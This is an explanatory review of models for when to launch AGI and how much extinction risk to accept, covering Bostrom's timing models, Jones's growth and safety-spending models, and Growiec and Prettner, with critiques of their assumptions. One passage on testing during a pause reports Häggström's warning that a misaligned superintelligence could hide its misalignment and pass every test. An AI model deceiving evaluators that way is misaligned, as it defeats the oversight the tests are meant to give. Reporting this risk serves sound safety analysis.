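If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.0763, or 32%, and the risk reaches it in just under nine years. Launching at that point gives a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to below 4%, but life expectancy would be only 414 years, because in the model 71% of people now alive would have died by then.

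| Safety progress per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 21.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

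(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader found the mistake by recoding the model.)

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, a year of waiting removes less risk from AGI than it adds from ordinary death. If it is very fast, the risk drops to an acceptable level within a year or two. Waits are longest when progress is between these extremes. People who launch early accept far more risk when progress is slow. At 1% progress they accept a risk of extinction of up to 69%, compared with 1% at 90% progress. The simple model's threshold of 97% applies only when there is no progress at all.

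Bostrom admits that he picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but the exact number matters very little for timing. With 10% safety progress, replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%, though one reader suspected that a million or a billion years would have given "launch immediately" almost everywhere. Whether AGI cures ageing at all matters much more. If it adds just 20 years, the threshold is 6.4%, and the wait from an initial risk of 50% grows from 9.4 years to 19.5.

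A more serious problem is that the model assumes a constant death rate. To get the right average of 40 remaining years, it has 2.5% of people die each year from the start. The actual figure is about 0.8%, or 170,000 deaths a day. During a ten-year wait, 22% of people would die in the model and about 8% in reality. With a death rate (m0) of 0.8% and safety progress of 5% a year, the threshold would be 12% instead of 32%. The 12% is a bit too low, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. Still, the model probably makes waiting a decade or two look considerably more harmful than it is.

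Another reader worried that the rule would never lead to a launch. If the best plan today is to wait three years, the reader argued, the best plan next year will be to wait another three, because the population will still have about 40 years left on average. But the launch depends on the level of risk, so the remaining wait gets shorter as long as safety work makes progress. In the example that starts at 50% risk, the risk a year later is 47.5% and the remaining wait is 7.8 years instead of 8.8. The launch date would keep moving back only if the expected progress repeatedly failed to happen.

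Bostrom describes two other ways people might postpone the launch indefinitely. They may treat an imminent danger as far worse than a distant one, and so plan to launch but back out each time the date approaches. Or the people in charge may always be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group has its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent indefinite delay unless a single actor or an international body controls the timing.

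### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far, a year of life has counted the same whenever it comes. Discounting future years at a yearly rate ρ (rho) lowers the threshold to (m0 − m1)/(r + m0 + ρ). Most of the benefit of a successful launch comes centuries from now and so counts for little, while a failed launch takes away the next few decades, which are discounted much less. With a 3% discount rate, an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best plan changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. With progress of 0.1% a year, the wait is 142 years, which for people alive today amounts to never launching.

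Raising the quality of life after AGI pushes the other way, because waiting now also means putting off the better life. But the effect has a ceiling. However large q1 becomes, the threshold never exceeds

(m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r),

which is 34% with a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress. Even with an infinitely good life on offer, someone facing a 50% risk should wait about three and a half years, since during that time the odds of getting that life improve faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

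Better lives after AGI can also make a higher discount rate shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it. With an initial risk of 50% and 10% safety progress, the best wait is 10.4 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 11.3 at 3% and 12.5 at 5% if life after AGI is no better than before. If it is twice as good, the waits are 7.7, 6.7 and 5.7 years. Impatient people want to avoid an early death, but they also want the better life to start soon, and the second motive is stronger when life after AGI is twice as good.

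Bostrom then adds the assumption that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Studies in health economics typically find that the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, which corresponds to a γ between 0.15 and 0.35. Bostrom uses 0.26 as his main value. The table adds one assumption at a time, with safety progress of 10% a year.

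| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Risk at launch, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| + 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| + life twice as good after AGI | none | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| + γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Each assumption moves the launch date by a few years, and the risk at launch stays between about 15% and 25%. Caution makes only a modest difference, partly because discounting already makes the gamble far less extreme. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years at double quality are worth 65 years of present life, and the 40 years without AGI are worth 18.

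### Pausing once AGI exists

All of these models treat AGI as ready to launch today. Bostrom's later models separate the years before AGI exists from any deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, at 25% for the next year, at 5% or 10% for five more years, and at 2% from then on. About 30% of the risk is therefore gone after 3.6 months and 48% after 1.3 years.

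If AGI is available now and the five-year stage brings 5% progress a year, then under the earlier assumptions about discounting, quality and caution, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends at a point where Bostrom assumes that progress slows. The model gives a good reason to keep pausing while safety work is going quickly, but the lengths of the pauses come largely from a schedule he made up as an illustration. If the burst of progress lasted longer, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% would also be longer.

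He also considers the case where society could shorten the years before AGI. Suppose AGI is five years away, safety progress until then is 5% a year, and the initial risk is 20% or 50%. The best plan is to get AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying is worthwhile because it brings forward the period when safety work is most productive and gives up only the slower progress of the years before.

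The plan depends on the pause happening. If the initial risk is 20%, the pause lowers it to about 10%, but a developer who hurries and then launches immediately takes the full 20%. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals. A pause of more than a year would therefore need an agreement or a government order, and he lists many ways attempts to arrange one could backfire.

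The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate while it lasts. If ordinary medicine cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old just as AGI became available, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom thinks a sudden change at that point would more likely raise the death rate, which would favour a shorter pause, because AI just short of AGI could help people make bioweapons or set off a major war.

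One reader complained that Bostrom models AI safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of longer lives without AGI, although he agrees that this could justify a much later launch. Bostrom answered that longevity medicine has made slow progress so far, and that AI short of AGI might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible. His answer is plausible but doesn't include an estimate, and he implicitly sets the chance to zero in the main tables.

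Developers can also use a pause to learn how dangerous a system is. In the most elaborate model, they don't know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. They test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk at the first test is 40%. A pass lowers this estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

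With testing, the best plan is a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. If AGI is available today, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose true initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years for one at 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% in one scenario. In another, the launch comes two years earlier on average and the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people still gain overall because they wait less.

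These gains depend on dangerous systems failing their tests. Criticizing Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence is likely to understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. Such a system would pass every time, and developers who followed the rule would launch it sooner than if they had not tested it.

### Priority to the old, the sick and the poor

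The best launch date varies widely from person to person. With 5% safety progress and no discounting, the threshold is 66% for someone who can expect ten more years of life and 23% for someone who can expect 60. If the risk today is 50%, the first should want an immediate launch and the second should want to wait 15 years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has even less reason to hurry. Their death rate already matches the rate the model assumes after AGI, so until they begin to age, waiting barely reduces their life expectancy.

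Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best timeline for AGI, because poor people have less time left on average and less to lose. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He says the gap in average remaining years is smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but it does not close.

Age is harder, because it isn't obvious whether an old person or a young one is worse off. Giving extra weight to people with few years left favours the old and an earlier launch, while giving it to people who have lived few years so far favours the young and a later one. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have the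 stronger claim just because he has lived less. Counting the total length of each life gives the two equal claims. In rich countries this measure still favours a somewhat earlier launch, because young people can expect decades of medical progress and so tend to live longer in total. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the result unclear.

The view that supports the longest delay to AGI is one Bostrom calls the "full cup". On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond that, even for centuries, adds little. The young would then bear most of the risk from AGI, since the old have already had their share of life. Bostrom suspects that people find this view attractive because old age now usually comes with illness, pain and loneliness, which AGI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up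 at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that people still value life well past 70, even in poor health, but it doesn't show whether the nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as the thirtieth. Someone who holds a milder version of the full-cup view, in which later years have some value but steadily less, would still want a later launch than Bostrom's main tables suggest.

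### Existing people and what they care about

Bostrom counts only people who exist now and excludes what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds, aliens and the possibility that the world is a simulation. He had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal view as well, but left that out because the paper was already long. He concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

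Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, because if anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out where one perspective leads. Häggström argues that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially when the people building AGI may read it and there may be no later paper. This is a criticism of Bostrom's priorities and doesn't show any error in his calculations. Bostrom also states the restriction openly, in the paper's subtitle and again at the start of its conclusions.

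Häggström finds the paper too narrow even as an account of what existing people want, because it measures their well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He says that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would probably find the question absurd and turn down even 1%. He has no survey to back this up, but if he is right, Bostrom's simple model implies that the average person values the long life less than about 1% more than the years they already have left. Some people may feel that way. Others are probably thinking of things the model omits, such as wanting their children to grow up or humanity to continue, or not wanting to gamble with other people's lives. Telling them they would be better off anyway is a form of paternalism, which Häggström rejects when the gamble has a high chance of killing everyone.

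Bostrom considers concern for others, but only for people already alive. He expects this concern to roughly cancel out, since an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person may want an earlier one for a parent's sake. Concern for people not yet born would not be offset in this way. Some person-affecting views also count people who will exist whatever we do. These arguably include many of the children born over the next few years, who would share young people's interest in waiting.

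Even a little concern for future people can delay the best launch date by years. One reader reran the first timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% annual safety progress, the best date for existing people is eight months away and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting 11 years instead reduces that to 1,008 years but lowers the risk from 19% to about 6%. In every case in Bostrom's table, the same sacrifice delays the launch by at least four years.

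With realistic death rates, that 11-year wait might not be a sacrifice. If 0.8% of people die each year, about 92% of those now alive would live to see the later launch, and 94% of that group would survive it, so 86% would survive overall. With a launch after eight months, 81% would. Even people who cared only about those now alive would then prefer to wait the 11 years, if they counted only years of life, did not discount future years, and assumed no improvement in quality of life.

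## The economists' view: trading growth against extinction

Bostrom counts years of life, and in his models wealth matters only because it makes each year better. Economists more often start from consumption and ask how much danger people should accept to get more of it. Charles Jones applied this approach to AGI in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). The highest tolerable risk of extinction in his models ranges from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on the assumptions.

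### When to switch the AI off

Jones begins with a deliberately crude model. While an AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, but each year of running it also has a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. After T years society switches the AI off, and the survivors keep the consumption they have reached for ever, with no further growth. For simplicity, society takes the whole risk at once and, if it survives, jumps straight to the higher consumption. Expected welfare is then proportional to

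exp(−δT) × u(c), where c = c0 × exp(gT).

Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption by the proportion g. This adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also puts the whole of u(c) at risk, at a cost of δ × u(c). Society should switch the AI off when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate don't appear because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

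Jones derives the present value of a year of life from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk implicitly values their life at $10 million. That figure is typical for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, and dividing it by those 40 years gives $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

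If the AI brings 10% growth at a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. In the table, c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| γ | Value of a year of life | Run the AI for | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
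|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + log c | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk, g/δ, is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not switch the AI on at all. The turning point is a yearly risk of 1.67%, or one-sixth of the growth rate. It doesn't depend on γ, which only affects how long to run the AI.

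Jones says the rates of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and nobody has a good way to measure them. He also chose 10% growth as a generous assumption about AI. With 5% growth, the turning point would be 0.83% a year. The simple model therefore can't settle whether to go ahead, because plausible guesses fall on both sides of the turning point.

Even when log utility favours the gamble in this model, it does so only narrowly, despite a 55-fold rise in consumption. A 67% chance of a life worth 10 is worth 6.7 in expectation, compared with 6 for leaving the AI off. If the true risk were 1.3% a year and society still ran the AI for 40 years, the expected value would be just under 6, and society would have done better never to switch it on.

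People with different incomes should also accept different levels of risk. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and should want the AI switched on at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, and should accept only a risk below 0.8%. Most people are poorer than the average American, so a planner using American figures will probably be more cautious than most people would be if they judged only by their own consumption and survival.

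### A one-time risk

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk of extinction at launch. If humanity survives, growth is permanently faster. Jones uses the model to calculate the highest launch risk worth taking, which doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He considers a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's discounted welfare.

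The planner's effective discount rate, R, is the pure discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births come into it because they add people to the sum, and deaths because they remove them. In the main case R is 2%. With γ at 2, total welfare per person alive today is

7/R − 1/(R + g).

The 7 is the ceiling on the utility of a year of life. The first term is total welfare if everyone were already at that ceiling, and the second is the shortfall, which faster growth reduces. Without AI, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and 10% growth, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The highest tolerable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

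| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption eliminates the shortfall and brings welfare to 350, but this raises the cutoff only to 7.1%. That is half the 1-in-7 limit that applies without ordinary growth, because ordinary growth would remove half of the shortfall anyway. With γ at 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones and many other economists find this unappealing, which is one reason they prefer values of γ above 1.

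The ceiling might be higher with AGI, because economists estimate γ from choices among goods that people can already buy, and AGI might create goods that no amount of money buys today. In a 2024 commentary on Jones's paper, the economist Tom Houlden mentions Philip Trammell's argument that a person with unlimited wealth lives better now than one could have a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. If AGI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, infinite consumption would be worth a 19% risk instead of 7.1%. Someone could therefore accept all of Jones's assumptions about how people value present goods and still disagree with his cutoff.

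### Longer lives and lower discounting

An AI that can raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. When Jones assumes that it halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cutoff for γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Almost all of the increase comes from the longer lives, since the cutoff would still be about 26% if the AI halved the death rate without raising growth.

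Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption is worth little to people whose utility is near its ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a full year of utility, just as extinction takes full years away. Halving the death rate lowers R from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, so a planner should accept up to a 25% chance of extinction to get it. This is why the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are both a little above 25%.

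Placing more weight on the future can move the cutoff in either direction. If AI makes consumption infinite but doesn't lengthen lives, cutting R from 2% to 0.55% lowers the cutoff for γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the cutoff approaches zero as R does. Ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to the ceiling, so AI only saves a patient planner some waiting, while extinction would end a future that now counts for much more.

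If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. R is now 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a successful launch makes the future about eleven times as valuable. A cutoff this high depends on R being almost zero. Because the birth rate stays the same, lower mortality also makes the population grow faster for ever, and a patient planner gives great weight to the additional people. Jones uses another example to show that the cutoff can be high without compounding population growth. If the same number of people are born every year and live twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount should accept a risk of up to 50%.

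### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same family of utility functions but reach much more cautious conclusions. Their planner compares growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with growth of 5% to 40% after one. In their main example, AI brings 30% growth, the discount rate is 3%, and γ is 1.5, a value they consider realistic. The highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction is then 0.28%. It falls to about 0.001% if γ is 2 and rises to 45% with log utility. (One passage gives the 0.28% figure as 0.0028%, but the table behind it has 0.0028 as a fraction.)

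They also consider an AI that starts out well aligned but cannot correct its goals when circumstances change. The planner should accept a probability of up to about 1.2% that this leads to extinction 50 years later. If extinction is certain, it must be at least 196 years away for takeover to be acceptable. At a discount rate of 3%, the years after that make up only about 0.28% of the value of the future, so this is the same limit expressed as a date. The planner should never accept a risk that keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of consumption.

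These results differ from Jones's almost entirely because the papers value being alive differently. Jones sets his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner assign zero utility to both death and bare subsistence, and measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 1.5, utility cannot exceed 2 and people already have 1.99, so even unlimited consumption would add less than half a per cent.

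On these assumptions, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million at Jones's figure of $40,000 per year. Jones himself infers a value of $250,000 from what people pay for safety. The table gives the tolerable one-time risk for every combination of the two papers' assumptions, with γ at 1.5 and no change in mortality.

| Growth and discount rates | Year of life worth 6 years of consumption | Worth 430 |
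|---|---|---|
| Jones's: growth rises from 2% to 10%, R is 2% | 10% | 0.18% |
| Growiec and Prettner's: from 1.75% to 30%, discount rate 3% | 16% | 0.28% |

Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates make the gamble look better than Jones's do, but their value of life lowers the tolerable risk by a factor of more than 50. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, their planner would accept certain extinction as soon as 63 years after the takeover, rather than requiring a delay of 196 years. This result comes from discounting at 3%, which gives everything after the 63rd year only about 15% of the total weight.

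The figure of 47,000 looks like yearly consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at a dollar a year. If subsistence were two dollars a day, people would consume about 64 times the subsistence level, a year of life would be worth 14 years of consumption, and the tolerable risk would be about 8%. Growiec and Prettner describe their conclusions as robust to a wide range of parameters. They vary growth, discounting and γ, but not the subsistence level, which largely determines the answer when γ is above 1. The subsistence level matters much less with log utility, because the logarithm of 47,000 is only 10.8.

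Jones's figure of six is therefore the better starting point, because it at least comes from evidence about what people will trade for safety. But that evidence covers small risks in a rich country, and people facing a large risk of death might demand far more than it suggests. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption instead of six, the 4.9% cutoff for γ = 2 would fall to 2.6%. The figure would have to be wrong by much more than that to bring the cutoff near 0.001%.

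Both papers also treat γ as a property of humanity as a whole. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few heads of AI companies might decide whether to deploy AGI, and that their business careers suggest they are more willing than most people to take risks. They also acknowledge that γ in these models describes both how evenly people want to spread consumption over time and how cautious they are about extinction, even though someone could care a lot about one and little about the other.

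### One shared risk and many separate ones

Jones's planner is indifferent between a policy that kills 10% of people for certain and one with a 10% chance of killing everyone, because each person faces the same chance of death. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this feeling could lower the cutoffs. Bostrom's critics made a similar point about his 97% figure.

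*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a reason for the difference that doesn't depend on valuing humanity for its own sake. Suppose an individual's risk of death is 1% a year and the risk of extinction is 0.1%. A selfish person should discount the future at the sum of the two, about 1.1%, since either event would prevent them from enjoying it. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants can subtract the birth rate. If the birth rate is also 1%, only the 0.1% risk of extinction remains, because births can make up for individual deaths in the family but not for extinction.

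Suppose extinction were twice as bad as Jones assumes, so that the loss equaled twice the whole value of a future without AI. With γ at 2, the cutoff would fall from 4.9% to about 2.5%, or from 29% to 17% if AI halved the death rate. The factor of two is arbitrary, and people who think mainly about those not yet born or about humanity's achievements might want a much larger one.

The same reasoning about births weakens the case for taking a large risk to extend lives. Jones holds the birth rate constant when the death rate falls. If people living to 200 had fewer children, and births fell as much as deaths, R would stay at 2% and the cutoff would return from 29% to 4.9%. The planner would see the same number of people alive at each date, with the same consumption, and would give no credit for their longer lives. A person who wants to go on living would find this a strange way to add up welfare.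 The 29% cutoff still makes sense as a statement about that person's own interest, if they discount their future by 1% a year on top of the risk of death, but whether it holds for total welfare depends on what happens to the birth rate.

AGI could also increase births or create digital people. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) assumes that AGI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The tolerable risk then rises from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. harsimony finds this too reckless and tries giving each addition to the population less value than the one before, as economists do with consumption. A logarithmic version lowers the tolerable risk to 36%, and a more sharply curved one lowers it to 8%. These figures mainly illustrate how much the result depends on the value of extra people. Few people have firm views about how sharply that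 value should decline as the population grows, and there is no equivalent of the value of a statistical life from which to estimate it.

Growiec and Prettner also find that acknowledging a risk of extinction could weaken the motive to prevent it. If people come to believe that the annual risk of extinction is higher, they should discount the future more heavily, which makes long-term investments less attractive. They note an exception for measures that people expect to reduce the risk itself. The effect also seems less important for a danger that comes only once, at the launch of AGI, because those who survive it need not discount later years for it.

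Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, gives a future under misaligned AI value only if people survive to enjoy it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) observes that such work assumes misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. The cutoffs, like Bostrom's figures, are limits on the risk of extinction, not the risk of misalignment.

### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

In Jones's simple model, consumption stops growing when society switches the AI off. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, instead assumes that consumption keeps growing at 2% a year without AI, and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With γ just above 1, growth of 10% with AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal number of years to run the AI falls from 37 to 15.

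The change matters even more when γ is 2. At any discount rate below 7%, a planner facing the same growth and risk should never switch the AI on, whereas in Jones's version they should run it for 4.5 years. Much of the apparent benefit of a short run came from comparing it with permanent stagnation. This objection doesn't apply to the 4.9% cutoff, because Jones's richer model already includes 2% growth without AI.

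Houlden also considers making AI safer before using it. In his example, an AI brings 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, and a six-month pause lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, it raises welfare by 3.27%. In the other cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain from added safety, and welfare falls by around 0.4%.

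Houlden at first found that when the planner could choose the length of the pause, the best choice in many cases was not to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had been settling on solutions that were better than others nearby but not the best overall. In the corrected results, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where it originally was not.

This error is easy to make here because a short pause can be worse than none even when a long one is better than both. In one example, γ is 2, the discount rate is 2%, and the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by about 10% for each year of waiting. A planner who starts immediately does best by running the AI for about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2.4%. It is better to wait about 15 years, until the yearly risk has fallen to 0.22%, and then run the AI for six years, at a total risk of 1.4%. Waiting raises total welfare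 by only about 1%, because ordinary growth continues either way and people with γ = 2 benefit little from faster growth.

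## The view that heavy spending on safety pays even for selfish reasons

Besides pausing development, a society can spend money to make AGI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AGI is coming and asks how much income people should give up to make extinction less likely. His answer is usually at least 1% of GDP a year, counting only the interests of people now alive. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion in the United States.

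### From Covid to the price of a life

Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and cut back their activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4%. A 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% or 10% for the existential risk from AI, depending on the wording of the question. If 0.3% justified giving up 4% of GDP, a risk many times larger might justify giving up more.

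Jones doesn't rely on this comparison, and he notes that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. He also doesn't discuss that people who stayed at home in 2020 protected themselves directly, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research gets only a tiny share of the benefit. The pandemic is good evidence that people will give up income to avoid death, but weaker evidence that they will do so to reduce a risk that everyone shares.

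The value of a statistical life, which Jones also uses in his growth models, gives a firmer starting point. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the evidence for it comes from surveys, purchases such as smoke alarms, and the extra pay for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Jones uses $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that would be roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is what removing the whole risk would be worth, so Jones also needs to know how much of the risk spending can remove.

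### The spending rule

In Jones's model, people have an income y, spend x of it on safety and consume the rest, c. At the end of the period, extinction strikes with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If they survive, the rest of their lives is worth V, discounted by a factor β. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

Another dollar spent on safety costs them u′(c), the value of a dollar of consumption. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(x), which is worth −δ′(x) × βV. They should keep spending until the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns this condition into a product of three factors:

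s / (1 − s) = η × δ × βV / (u′(c) × c),

where s is the share of income spent on safety. The first factor, η (eta), is the responsiveness of risk to spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the size of the risk. The third is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones picks a low value for each. He sets the risk at 1% and η at 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower the risk to 0.9999%. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 years of consumption at the American average of $56,000. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

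For his main results he has to specify how the risk responds to much larger sums. He assumes a risk of 1% over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP removes half of the other half, which lowers the risk to 0.75%. After a total of X years' worth of GDP, the risk in per cent is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^X.

With γ at 2, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP.

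He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random from between 0 and 2% and varying the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the dangerous period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In his main case, making either the risk or the effectiveness of spending five times smaller would bring the optimum to zero.

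### Ten years of spending at the price of one

These percentages look far too high. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk in his main case would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The table makes the same comparison for his other cases, using his valuation of a life at about 120 years of consumption. (This is lower than 180 because people will be ten years older when the danger comes, and because he discounts the future slightly.)

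| Case | Jones's best spending, per year | Cost over ten years, in years of GDP | Value of the risk removed, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
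| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% | 3.0 | 1.6 |

In every row the spending costs more than it is worth. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of safety spending as one. His rough estimate from the value of a statistical life doesn't have this problem, because he divides the $100,000 by the number of years.

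A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. In his August 2025 slides, Jones restates the main assumption as the claim that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That would cost about $85,000 per person, but at $10 million per life the reduction is worth $25,000, so nobody acting selfishly should pay for it.

Charging for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's 15.8% is correct for a risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5%. The next table gives the corrected optimal spending levels, still on the assumption that half of the risk can be removed.

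| Share of removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | Risk of 1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 7.2% a year |
| 50% (Jones's main case) | 0 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 80% | 0 | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 2.2% | 5.5% | 6.9% |

Under Jones's main assumption about effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. In his simulations, the share of runs in which the best amount to spend is zero would rise from a third to roughly 85%. The lower bound, 1.8% of a single year's income, needs the same adjustment. It equals 0.18% a year for a decade, or about $56 billion a year in the United States.

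A result from information security supports the lower figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, it is never best to spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on protection. The removable loss in Jones's main case is 60% of a year's GDP, so the ceiling is about 22% of a year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years. No assumption about effectiveness could bring the best level of spending near 15.8%.

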